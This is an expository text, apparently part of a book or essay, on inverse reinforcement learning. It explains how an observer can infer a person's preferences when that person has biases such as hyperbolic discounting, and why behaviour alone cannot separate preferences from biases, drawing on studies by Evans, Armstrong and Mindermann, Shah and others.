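An observer who suspects that Ana errs in a particular way can add that error to the model as another unknown and estimate it along with her preferences. Each candidate explanation is then a combination of a reward function, a set of beliefs and a bias:

P(reward, beliefs, bias | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward, beliefs, bias) × P(reward, beliefs, bias)

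The likelihood now has to allow for the mistakes that the bias would cause.

Suppose Ana prefers either black coffee or milky coffee, which takes longer because she has to warm the milk. She may also have a weakness for whatever is quickest once it is within reach. The observer thinks the two preferences equally likely and gives the weakness a probability of 0.2. Ana then takes out the milk, puts it back and drinks black coffee.

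| Ana prefers | Weakness for quick rewards | Prior | Probability of what she did | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Black | Yes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Milky | No | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Milky | Yes | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The observer is now 75% sure that Ana prefers milky coffee, although she drank it black. Without the weakness in the model, the probability would have stayed at 50%. The preference and the weakness also depend on each other. If Ana later said she prefers black coffee, the probability that she has the weakness would fall from 60% to 20%. An observer who had given the weakness a probability of 2% would be only 55% sure that she prefers milky coffee.

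### Discounting that reverses a preference

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a model of this kind in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. It covers two sources of error, false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*. Under the usual exponential discounting, each extra day of waiting shrinks a reward's weight by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t days away has the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a higher k means stronger discounting. This weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

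With k = 0.2, the same person makes opposite choices depending on how far away the money is:

| Choice | Value of 100 | Value of 110 | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 now or 110 tomorrow | 100 | 110/1.2 = 91.7 | 100 |
| 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 days | 100/7 = 14.3 | 110/7.2 = 15.3 | 110 |

A hyperbolic discounter who chooses the 110 a month ahead will change their mind when the 100 is less than five days away. An exponential discounter makes the same choice however far away the payments are, waiting the extra day for the 110 at γ = 0.95 and taking the 100 at γ = 0.9. The hyperbolic discounter can similarly decide in the evening to make filter coffee the next day and then reach for the jar in the morning.

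### Foreseeing a change of mind

What a person does depends on whether they expect to change their mind, as well as on their discount function. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of joining a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step later are worth 30. At k = 1, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before joining. After joining, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

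A *naive* agent doesn't foresee this, so they pay for the membership and then go home. A *sophisticated* agent knows they wouldn't exercise and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate also define a *resolute* agent, who joins and exercises because they stick to the original plan whatever they feel later.

Evans and colleagues allow for naive and sophisticated agents. In their model, the value of taking action a in state s after a delay of d is

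V(s, a, d) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected value of V(s′, a′, d + 1)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. The two kinds of agent predict a′ differently. A naive agent assumes that they will choose a′ using the delay d + 1, as if they will still see things as they do today. A sophisticated agent predicts a′ with the delay set back to zero, which is how the choice will look when they get there. Both kinds make their real choices at d = 0, using the Boltzmann formula.

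### A walk past the doughnut shop

The main example in Evans and colleagues is a walk to lunch on a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. One branch is near the starting point, and the other is beside the shortest route to the café. Alice sets off along that route, turns aside at the second branch and eats a doughnut. Beth eats at the café after taking a longer route that avoids the second branch.

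Alice's walk makes little sense whichever food she prefers. If she wanted a doughnut, the first branch was closer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Naive hyperbolic discounting can explain it. Evans and colleagues give each place an immediate reward and a delayed one, which arrives a step later. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 at once and −8 a step later, and a café meal is worth nothing at once and 10 a step later. The near branch is 3 steps from the start, the second branch is 5, and the café is 7 by the short route or 8 by the long one. At k = 1 per step, the options are worth:

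| Position | Near branch | Second branch | Café, short route | Café, long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 0.52 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| One step from the second branch | – | 2.33 | 2.00 | – |

Alice heads for the café because it has the highest value to her at the start, but four steps later the doughnut is worth more. Beth has the same preferences but knows that the short route would end at the second branch, which is worth only 0.52 to her at the start, so she takes the long route. If the long route were closed, she would go straight to the near branch.

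With these numbers and no random errors, the observer can infer from Alice's failure that the café meal is worth more than 8.1, or she would have gone to the near branch, and less than 11.7, or she would have walked past the second branch. The model of Evans and colleagues gives the same pattern, in which the café is better than the doughnut shop but not by too much. It also allows for the possibility that Alice is very erratic.

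A false belief could also explain Beth's route. Suppose the long way round passes the noodle shop, which is closed. She may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. This explanation requires that she likes noodles and thought the shop was open. If she knew it was closed, her walk would provide no evidence about how much she likes noodles.

Evans and colleagues compute the posterior by dividing the possible values of the rewards, beliefs, k and β into a grid and scoring every combination. They use a uniform prior within set limits. The result is exact on the grid, but the method is practical only because the problem is small.

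### Do people make the same inferences?

Evans and colleagues tested in three experiments whether people also explain these walks by temptation and false beliefs. In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's walk, after seeing two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or liking a long walk.

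In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier walks and knew nothing about the walker's beliefs. They wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. This time they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. One wrote that Alice hadn't known there was a closer doughnut shop. For each walk, the model's three most likely kinds of explanation were the same as people's. It gave temptation a lower score because temptation produces these walks only if the rewards fall within a narrow range. A bias that can explain the behaviour is therefore not always the most likely explanation.

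In the third experiment, 50 people saw three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café by the long route. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the walker preferring the café, and 54% of participants agreed. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The agreement between the first model and participants is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reported margin of error on the 54% is 7 points, so participants may have been evenly split. The share of people who choose an answer is also a different quantity from one observer's confidence in it.

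Like the maze experiments, these measure how well a model agrees with human observers, who may be wrong. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgement.

### Six days of procrastination

Leaving out a bias can make an observer confidently wrong about how much someone cares. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working has a utility of −1 for her, and finishing brings a later reward R, which the observer wants to estimate. The reward is slightly larger if she finishes early, so a perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice waits until the last day.

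A naive hyperbolic discounter can behave like this even if the task matters a lot to them. Suppose R is 12 and arrives a week after Alice does the work, and k = 1 per day. Doing the work today is worth −1 + 12/8 = 0.50 to her, and doing it tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 12/9 = 0.83. She puts it off and faces the same comparison the next day. On the last day, her only alternative is to get nothing, so she does the work.

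Steinhardt and Evans compared two models. One assumed that Alice was rational apart from random errors, and the other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After six days of waiting, the model without discounting gave a very high probability that R was too small to justify the work, meaning that Alice didn't care about the task. The model with discounting never gave this a high probability. When Alice finally did the work, the first model's estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had started, so nine days of observation had provided almost no information about what she wanted. That model could explain the whole sequence only if she was acting almost at random.

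The model with discounting did better partly because it assumed that the work was equally unpleasant every day. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) drops that assumption. If some days are easier than others, someone with no bias may wait in the hope of an easier day, and become less choosy as the deadline approaches. Heidhues and Strack's simpler model of temptation multiplies all future rewards by an extra factor, where 1 means no bias and lower values mean a stronger pull towards the present. They assume that the observer knows the exact probability that the person finishes on each day.

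Even then, an observer can't infer the bias from finishing times. If the probability of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, then for any value of the factor, some unchanging distribution of daily costs and benefits can explain the data. Heidhues and Strack prove this for people who foresee their temptation fully and for those who don't foresee it at all. In one of their examples, the person has no bias, and the observer knows the mean and variance of the daily payoffs but assumes the wrong shape for their distribution. The estimated factor is between 0.56 and 0.82, depending on the assumed shape, and some of these wrong models fit the data almost perfectly.

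In the same example, 20 days of data could be enough to estimate the factor closely if the observer also knew how much the person would pay each day to keep the option of waiting, and knew the person's long-run discount factor. Five days of data would provide almost no information.

### When errors reveal preferences

Alice's detour to the doughnut shop gave the observer both a lower and an upper limit on the value of the café. If she had been perfectly rational and walked straight there, the observer would have learned only that she preferred it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show that this can happen with many kinds of bias. They start from the calculation that a perfectly rational agent repeats until the values stop changing:

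V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

They then change one part of it at a time.

| Part changed | New version | Human tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Better actions are only more likely | Random error (Boltzmann) |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Likely outcomes seem more certain | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Good or bad outcomes seem more likely | Optimism or pessimism |
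| Size of rewards | Losses count for more than gains | Loss aversion |
| Sum of rewards | Only the largest reward counts | Judging an experience by its peak |
| Discounting | Lower γ, a short horizon or a hyperbolic curve | Short-sightedness |

Chan and colleagues simulated agents with each bias in 20 small random environments, each with 10 states and 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps and knew the exact type and strength of the bias. With 30 steps, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the agent's behaviour revealed more about its rewards than perfectly rational behaviour did. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the rewards harder to infer.

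A bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In one driving simulation, a driver merges into traffic and an observer tries to work out which of four reward functions the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four. A driver who plans only three steps ahead starts overtaking by going off the road if they care a lot about speed, but otherwise merges normally. The observer gave the true reward function a typical probability of 0.50 with the short-sighted driver and 0.25 with the far-sighted one, which is no better than guessing.

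Part of the advantage comes from ordinary noise, which most inference methods already assume. If Ana always chose the better drink, the observer would learn only which one she preferred. If she chose it 73% of the time, the observer could also estimate how much she preferred it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some simple choices, Boltzmann behaviour can reveal the reward function completely while perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing. But the proof assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, and one morning in Ana's kitchen is far too short to estimate those percentages.

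The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse in the random environments than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid example, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond its planning horizon. The observer wrongly infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

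A roughly correct model of the bias was often good enough. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Mistaking a short planning horizon for a low γ, or the reverse, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. But the Boltzmann observer in these comparisons always used β = 10. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that fitting β to the data helped with many biases, so the fixed β may explain some of that observer's poor performance. All the agents were simulated.

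### Correcting for a known discount function

Suppose the observer knows exactly how Ana discounts the future and wants to help her do what she would choose if she were consistent. Skalse and Abate prove that her behaviour may not contain enough information to identify that choice, even with unlimited data.

A small example shows the problem. Ana can make black coffee at once, or warm some milk and drink a milky coffee at the next step. Two reward functions fit her behaviour equally well:

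| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Black coffee | 4 | 4 |
| Warming the milk | −2 | 2 |
| Drinking the milky coffee | 10 | 2 |
| Milky coffee plan, hyperbolic discounting (k = 1) | −2 + 10/2 = 3 | 2 + 2/2 = 3 |
| Milky coffee plan, exponential discounting (γ = 0.9) | −2 + 9 = 7 | 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 |

As a hyperbolic discounter, Ana values the milky coffee plan at 3 under either reward function, so at β = 1 she makes black coffee 73% of the time. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, she should make milky coffee under reward A and black coffee under reward B. The observer can't tell from her choices which drink a helper should encourage.

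According to Skalse and Abate, for any true reward function, another one produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. This happens in nearly every environment where episodes have a limited length and the agent's actions make some difference. It applies to naive, sophisticated and resolute agents with Boltzmann noise, provided that their first-step discount differs from the exponential discount factor γ. If the first-step discount equals γ but the agent's discounting isn't exponential, this still happens in some environments.

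The chore and treat rewards diverged in the same way when γ changed. The problem matters more for a hyperbolic discounter because her plans conflict with one another, so the helper has a reason to replace her discounting with a more consistent form.

The theorem shows that a misleading reward function exists, but not that it is plausible. If the observer has good reason to think that Ana finds warming milk a chore, reward B becomes unlikely. That information has to come from the prior or another source, such as asking her.

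### Choosing which biases to include

The examples so far assume that the observer's list of possible biases includes the right one. Several mechanisms can produce the same reversal of preference, and they don't all call for the same help.

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models a person's choices as a compromise between an impulsive system and a deliberate one. In an example, a doughnut is worth 1 to the impulsive system and −1 to the deliberate one, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 to the impulsive system and 1 to the deliberate one. Choosing the kale takes mental effort, so the model subtracts ψ times the value the impulsive system gives up. If ψ = 3, kale now is worth 1 − 3 = −2, which is less than the doughnut's −1. If the person is choosing for tomorrow, with discount factors of 0.6 for the impulsive system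 and 0.99 for the deliberate one, kale is worth 0.99 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.81 and the doughnut is worth −0.99. The person therefore eats a doughnut today but would order kale for tomorrow, even though both systems discount exponentially.

Peysakhovich simulated such agents on a grid with one doughnut and one kale smoothie. They walked around the doughnut to reach the smoothie, but ate the doughnut if they started close to it. Standard IRL inferred that they liked doughnuts, even with plenty of data and the true discount factors. A model with the correct two systems inferred that only the impulsive system liked them. The results also depended on whether the model correctly assumed that the impulsive system did or didn't anticipate the agent's later self-control. A model that wrongly assumed it didn't inferred the wrong preferences, while one that wrongly assumed it did still ranked them correctly.

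Sometimes the apparent bias may have little to do with temptation. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked 500 people to value delayed payments, and also immediate payments that shrank by 4% a given number of times. Impatience could not affect the second task, yet people's answers followed almost the same hyperbolic pattern. Fitting the standard model of temptation to these answers gave a factor of 0.85, where 1 would mean no bias, even though only calculation mistakes could have caused the deviation. People who were confident in their choices about delayed payments came close to discounting exponentially.

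The study shows that a hyperbolic curve can fit someone's choices well without explaining them. It measured how people value money, so it doesn't show that Ana miscalculates when she reaches for the jar. She might be grateful to someone who hid the jar if she is giving in to temptation, but if she has misjudged how long the milk takes to warm, telling her would be enough.

Observers can make the list more flexible. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), for example, describes an IRL method that estimates the parameters of a discount function from a person's decisions, so the observer needn't assume a particular k. But someone still has to decide that the problem lies in discounting. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* likewise starts from a fixed list of attention biases, and leaves estimating them jointly with rewards to future work.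 No single template covers every bias because, as *What are biases anyway* argues, the word "bias" refers to different kinds of mathematical objects. A steep discount curve changes how Ana values outcomes, a false belief changes which outcomes she expects, and a limited search changes which plans she considers.

If the observer added every known bias to the list, Ana's unopened milk could be explained by temptation, a false belief, optimism about how long she had, or many combinations of these with different tastes in coffee. With only twelve minutes of evidence, the observer's conclusion about what she likes would depend largely on how common they thought each bias was before watching her.

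## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases

More recordings of Ana might not settle which preferences and biases she has. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that a shortage of data is not the only problem. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the "easy" version of the problem, but thought researchers had made very little headway on it.

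With such a table, a robot could copy Ana exactly, even taking the milk out and putting it back unopened. To do better than Ana, it would have to know which of her actions are mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. For this reason Christiano calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair". Making predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve a model, doesn't help here because the table already predicts everything Ana does. Asking what the human brain is optimising doesn't help either, since the most principled answer is probably reproductive success, which the robot can't use to work out Ana's preferences about coffee.

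Christiano accepts that the inference works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Designing a city or running a company probably isn't such a domain. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that researchers will never realistically remove all the ambiguity, except possibly in very narrow domains.

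### Any preferences fit any behaviour

Christiano gave reasons for pessimism but no proof. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, supplied one. They also assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy and exactly how the environment works. The observer has to split the policy into a reward function R and a decision procedure D (which they call a "planner"), so that

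D(R) = Ana's policy

In this setting, Ana always does the same thing in the same state, and every reward lies between −1 and 1. The state can include everything that has happened to her so far, so she can still behave differently on different mornings.

Now choose any reward function, such as one in which Ana loves cold tea and hates coffee. Let D be a procedure that produces Ana's actual policy whatever reward function it receives. This pair fits everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it shows that behaviour puts no limit at all on R until the observer assumes something about D. An observer who uses Bayes' rule runs into the same gap, because the likelihood of a reward function is a sum over all the possible procedures:

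P(policy | R) = Σ P(policy | R, D) P(D)

The observer can't calculate this without a prior over procedures, P(D). Armstrong and Mindermann see the need for this prior as a case of David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *degenerate*.

| Explanation | Reward for what Ana does | Reward for anything else | Decision procedure | What she loses at each step |
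|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Acts as Ana acts, whatever the reward | 0 |
| She wants each action she takes | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 0 |
| She wants the opposite | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | 1 |

When Ana puts the milk back, for example, she may be indifferent to everything and simply be someone who puts milk back at that point. She may want to put it back for its own sake, just as she wanted to take it out two minutes earlier. Or she may always do what she least wants to do, which at that moment is to put the milk back. All three explanations correctly predict every action, although none of them involves her wanting a drink.

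Less extreme assumptions also change what the observer can learn from the same record. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who is still learning how to get what they want. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can generally learn only which action the person prefers in each state. If the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, the observer can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the person visits each state.

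### Watching Ana in other kitchens

When the observer knows how the agent makes decisions, watching it in new environments can remove most of the ambiguity about its rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an observer who watches a perfectly rational agent in environments the observer chooses. The agent's behaviour in each environment rules out the reward functions under which that behaviour would not have been optimal. If the observer can choose freely how actions lead to new states, the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required. The observer still cannot determine the scale of the rewards or a constant added to all of them, or rule out that the agent wants nothing at all.

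New environments can help an observer test the explanation that "she wants each action she takes". Rawat and Rust point out that one version of this explanation, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability, fits Boltzmann behaviour perfectly. In the empty-fridge example, the chore reward predicted that Ana would go to the fridge 2% of the time instead of her usual 47%. The logarithmic reward predicts 47% whether or not the fridge is empty, because it gives her no reason to care what her actions lead to. If the observer is sure of the Boltzmann formula, they can tell the two rewards apart by watching her on enough mornings when the fridge is empty.

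This test fails if the observer doesn't know the procedure. Suppose Ana goes to the empty fridge 2% of the time. The observer can keep the logarithmic reward and conclude that her decision procedure treats empty fridges differently. More generally, the observer can treat the two kitchens as one larger environment, in which the state includes whether the fridge is empty. All three degenerate explanations also fit Ana's policy for this larger environment, and they would still fit if the observer added more kitchens.

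Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker player who has a strong hand and will lose only if her opponent holds one particular pair of cards. She decides to stay in. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from the opponent's confidence that she will lose. These two explanations give her opposite preferences. If she knew her opponent's cards and folded a losing hand, that would be evidence that she wants the money, but only if we assume that her decision procedure is good at getting her what she wants.

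### What a helper could lose

A robot that doesn't know what Ana wants might try to play it safe by keeping its policy's *regret* low. Regret is how much less reward Ana gets than she would from a helper who knew her preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a limit on how safe such a robot can be. They studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. If any kind of error is possible, the robot can't tell which reward is false, the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to a helper whose unreliable signal is a person's behaviour.

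The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the reverse of a reward r is 1 − r. Suppose that over t steps the best possible total under the original reward is M, the worst is m, and the robot's policy gets G. Under the reversed reward, the best possible total is t − m and the policy gets t − G. The policy's regret is therefore M − G under the original reward and G − m under the reverse. These add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least half of M − m. For the reward function with the widest gap between M and m, that gap is the largest regret any policy could have, so the robot's regret under that function or its reverse is at least half the maximum.

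Suppose the robot makes Ana one drink on each of ten mornings. She values either milky coffee at 1 and black coffee at 0, or the reverse. If the robot makes milky coffee every time and she prefers black, its regret is 10, the maximum. If it alternates, its regret is 5 whichever she prefers, and no other policy can guarantee a lower regret.

This describes the worst case, when the robot can't rule out any preferences, and doesn't mean that a helper will usually lose half of what is at stake. If the robot had good reason to be 99% sure that Ana prefers milky coffee, making it every morning would have an expected regret of only 0.1. NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, published its reviews of an earlier draft. One reviewer saw little new in this part, because Everitt and colleagues' theorem already covered it, and considered the simplicity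 result the main contribution.

### Preferring simple explanations

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This rule, known as Occam's razor, avoids the problem raised by many theorems of this kind. It would also seem to rule out a decision procedure contrived to hide Ana's love of cold tea.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *description length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones by repeating the pair, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses generally has to contain those results. An observer who prefers simple explanations can, for example, halve an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit in its program.

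Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for any pair that fits Ana's policy. Applying that pair's procedure to its reward function produces her policy, so adding a little code to the program gives a program for the policy. A little more code turns the policy into any of the degenerate explanations. For "she wants nothing", that code is "ignore the reward and follow this policy", plus a reward of zero. For "she wants each action she takes", it is "take the action with the highest reward", plus a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. Reversing the signs gives the third explanation. If the extra code never takes more than c bits in total, each degenerate explanation is at most K + c bits long. No pair that fits is shorter than K, so all three are within c bits of the simplest.

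An observer can also reverse an explanation by adding only enough code for two changes of sign. Whatever Ana's true reward function R and procedure D are, the observer can replace R with −R, and D with a procedure that flips the sign of the reward it receives and then does what D would do. The two changes cancel, so her behaviour stays the same. The new explanation keeps every detail of how she thinks but reverses what she wants.

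Both results are proved, but they depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c is low enough, and rely on intuition to judge how low that is. In ordinary languages, finding the action with the highest reward takes only a loop and a comparison, so a small c is plausible. But someone could invent a language that encodes Ana's true preferences and biases as a single 0 and requires enormous programs for everything else, and the results would fail in that language.

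Even a small c can change the probabilities a lot. If the sign changes add 10 bits, a prior that halves with each bit favours the original explanation over its reverse by 1,024 to 1. But the reversed explanation might be shorter in another language, so an observer who relies on those 10 bits is relying on a detail of the language rather than on anything about Ana.

The claim that Occam's razor would lead the observer away from the truth also requires the sensible explanation, in which Ana wants a drink and has some ordinary human weaknesses, to be much longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and their arguments are mostly qualitative. A sensible explanation has to include how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods,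 and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions, so the policy alone doesn't seem to determine them. Despite centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple rule for extracting preferences from behaviour.

These arguments show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the shortest explanation. Ana's policy is complicated too, because a human brain produces it. The shortest program for the policy might store what she wants and simulate how she decides. The degenerate explanations would then have to include the sensible one, and would be slightly longer. The best reply is that a sensible explanation also specifies how much she loses by each mistake, while the degenerate ones set that loss to 0 or 1 everywhere.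 Recording those losses takes extra code unless they follow from her policy in some simple way. This makes the conjecture plausible, but the fact that no one has yet found a simple rule for deriving them is weak evidence that none exists.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't clearly help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate explanations stay simple when the measure counts running time as well as program length. For two of the three, they must assume that the decision procedure can read the program that calculates the reward. Requiring the reward function and the decision procedure to be about equally complicated would rule out all three, but it might still allow a mixture in which Ana wants nothing before noon and wants each action she takes after noon.

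### How people manage anyway

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An observer can't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone.

One objection to the theorem is that real observers have sensible priors. Anyone watching Ana knows that people like hot drinks and rarely spend twelve minutes doing what they least want to do. This doesn't refute the theorem, because such a prior is a normative assumption. When two explanations predict the same behaviour, only the prior can favour one over the other. If the observer starts out thinking it 1,000 times more likely that Ana wants a drink than that she wants to avoid one and always fails, the odds will stay at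 1,000 to 1 however long the observer watches.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such explanations to a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist can use either theory to predict an orbit. But a helper has to act on one account of what Ana wants, and accounts that predict the same behaviour can call for opposite actions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly argues that the point of attributing preferences to people is to find out what would satisfy them, rather than to predict them better.

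The prior also has to be right about which actions are mistakes. A reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes an AI that decides someone doesn't really want coffee and that they drink it only because they can't wake up without it. By similar reasoning, the AI could decide that people really want heroin, because they would act as if they wanted it once they had tried it, and that avoiding it is a mistake. Most people would reject the second conclusion because of what they already believe about addiction and a good life.

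The observer could also ask Ana about her preferences, but her answers are behaviour too, so a complete policy already includes them. If she says that she likes her coffee black and takes the milk out from habit, someone who wanted to take every action she takes would say the same. Her answer is evidence about her preferences only if the observer assumes that she knows them and is trying to report them truthfully. With that assumption, the observer can learn more from one sentence than from a thousand mornings of watching her without asking.

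The assumption is often reasonable, but what people say can conflict with what they do. *Learning (meta-)preferences* examines a method that assumes people know their own reward function, and finds that nothing in the method's design determines whether their words or their actions show what they really want. The paper suggests counting something as a bias only if the person would agree that it is one. This is also a normative assumption, and it needs care. For example, someone might agree that their choice between two things shouldn't depend on what else is available, and still sensibly take the second-largest piece of cake to avoid seeming greedy.

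The observer can assume that Ana uses the same decision procedure for coffee, chess and driving, or that other people use it too. This rules out procedures made up for a single morning, but it doesn't separate preferences from biases. "Take the action with the highest immediate reward" can still be everyone's procedure in every task, as long as each person wants to do exactly what they do. The observer can also reverse everybody's preferences and give them all the same reversed procedure.

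A shared procedure becomes much more informative if the observer knows what people want in some of the tasks. If chess players want to win, a procedure that always picks the worst move can't explain why they often do. If Ana makes decisions in the kitchen roughly as she does at chess, the observer can rule out that procedure there too. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that an observer must either assume how people turn preferences into behaviour or learn it from examples where the preferences are known. Its method learns from such examples, and requires the new behaviour to come from the same kind of decision-making. Watching Ana make coffee still can't confirm the assumptions that chess players want to win and that she makes coffee the way she plays chess.

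Looking inside the agent would reveal information that the policy leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for their poker player. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if that chance is high, while the other estimates it from the opponent's behaviour and stays in if it is low. Both stay in with this hand, but anyone reading the code could see which one is designed to win money. But the reader still has to trust that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents it. Similarly, an observer who could record every signal in Ana's brain would still have to work out which signals represented what she wanted.

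## Assumptions and experiments that help separate them

Since any preferences can fit Ana's behaviour, more recordings of ordinary mornings won't be enough to identify hers. An assumption about how she decides could help, as could evidence from situations she wouldn't normally meet in her kitchen.

### Learning the decision procedure from examples

Hand-built models of bias work only if someone has thought of the right bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid them by training a neural network to imitate the decision procedure itself. The network takes a map and a reward for each square, and outputs a policy. Its layers mimic value iteration, a standard calculation that finds the best policy by repeatedly updating the value of each square from its neighbours. Training can turn this into a biased version.

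They assume throughout that the agent makes decisions in the same way in similar environments, so they use one network for all of them. The same behaviour could still come from an agent that has the opposite preferences and always chooses the worst action according to them, so they add one of two further assumptions.

One assumption is that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks. The observer trains the network on 7,000 such tasks until its policies match the agent's, then freezes it. In each of 1,000 other tasks, the observer adjusts the rewards until the network reproduces what the agent did. Ana's observer could meet this assumption by setting her tasks with prizes. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Shah for a podcast in 2020, suggests paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning, so they are worth twice as much as one to anyone who maximises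 expected value.

The other assumption is that the agent is close to optimal, in which case the observer doesn't need to know any of the rewards. The observer first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent and uses it to make an initial guess at the rewards in 8,000 tasks. The observer then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the real agent's behaviour. Because the network starts out optimal, it should end up only mildly biased.

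Shah and colleagues tested both methods on random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. They simulated an optimal agent, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted agent, and two agents that overestimated or underestimated how reliably their moves would work. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise, which made twelve agents. To score a method, they planned perfectly using the rewards it inferred, then calculated what share of the highest possible true reward that plan would earn.

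| Observer's model of the agent | Agents without noise | Agents with noise | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on an optimal agent | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained on a Boltzmann agent | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts optimal, then adapts | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact value iteration, no bias | 96% | 48% | 72% |

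On average, learning the decision procedure worked better than assuming either standard model with the same kind of network. But for agents without noise, it did no better than assuming that they were optimal, while an exact calculation that ignored their biases scored 96%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an inexact network was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. That is true of the agents without noise, but with noise, the exact calculation did much worse than the learned networks and scored only 9% for two of the agents. The study doesn't show how an exact calculation with β fitted to each agent would have done.

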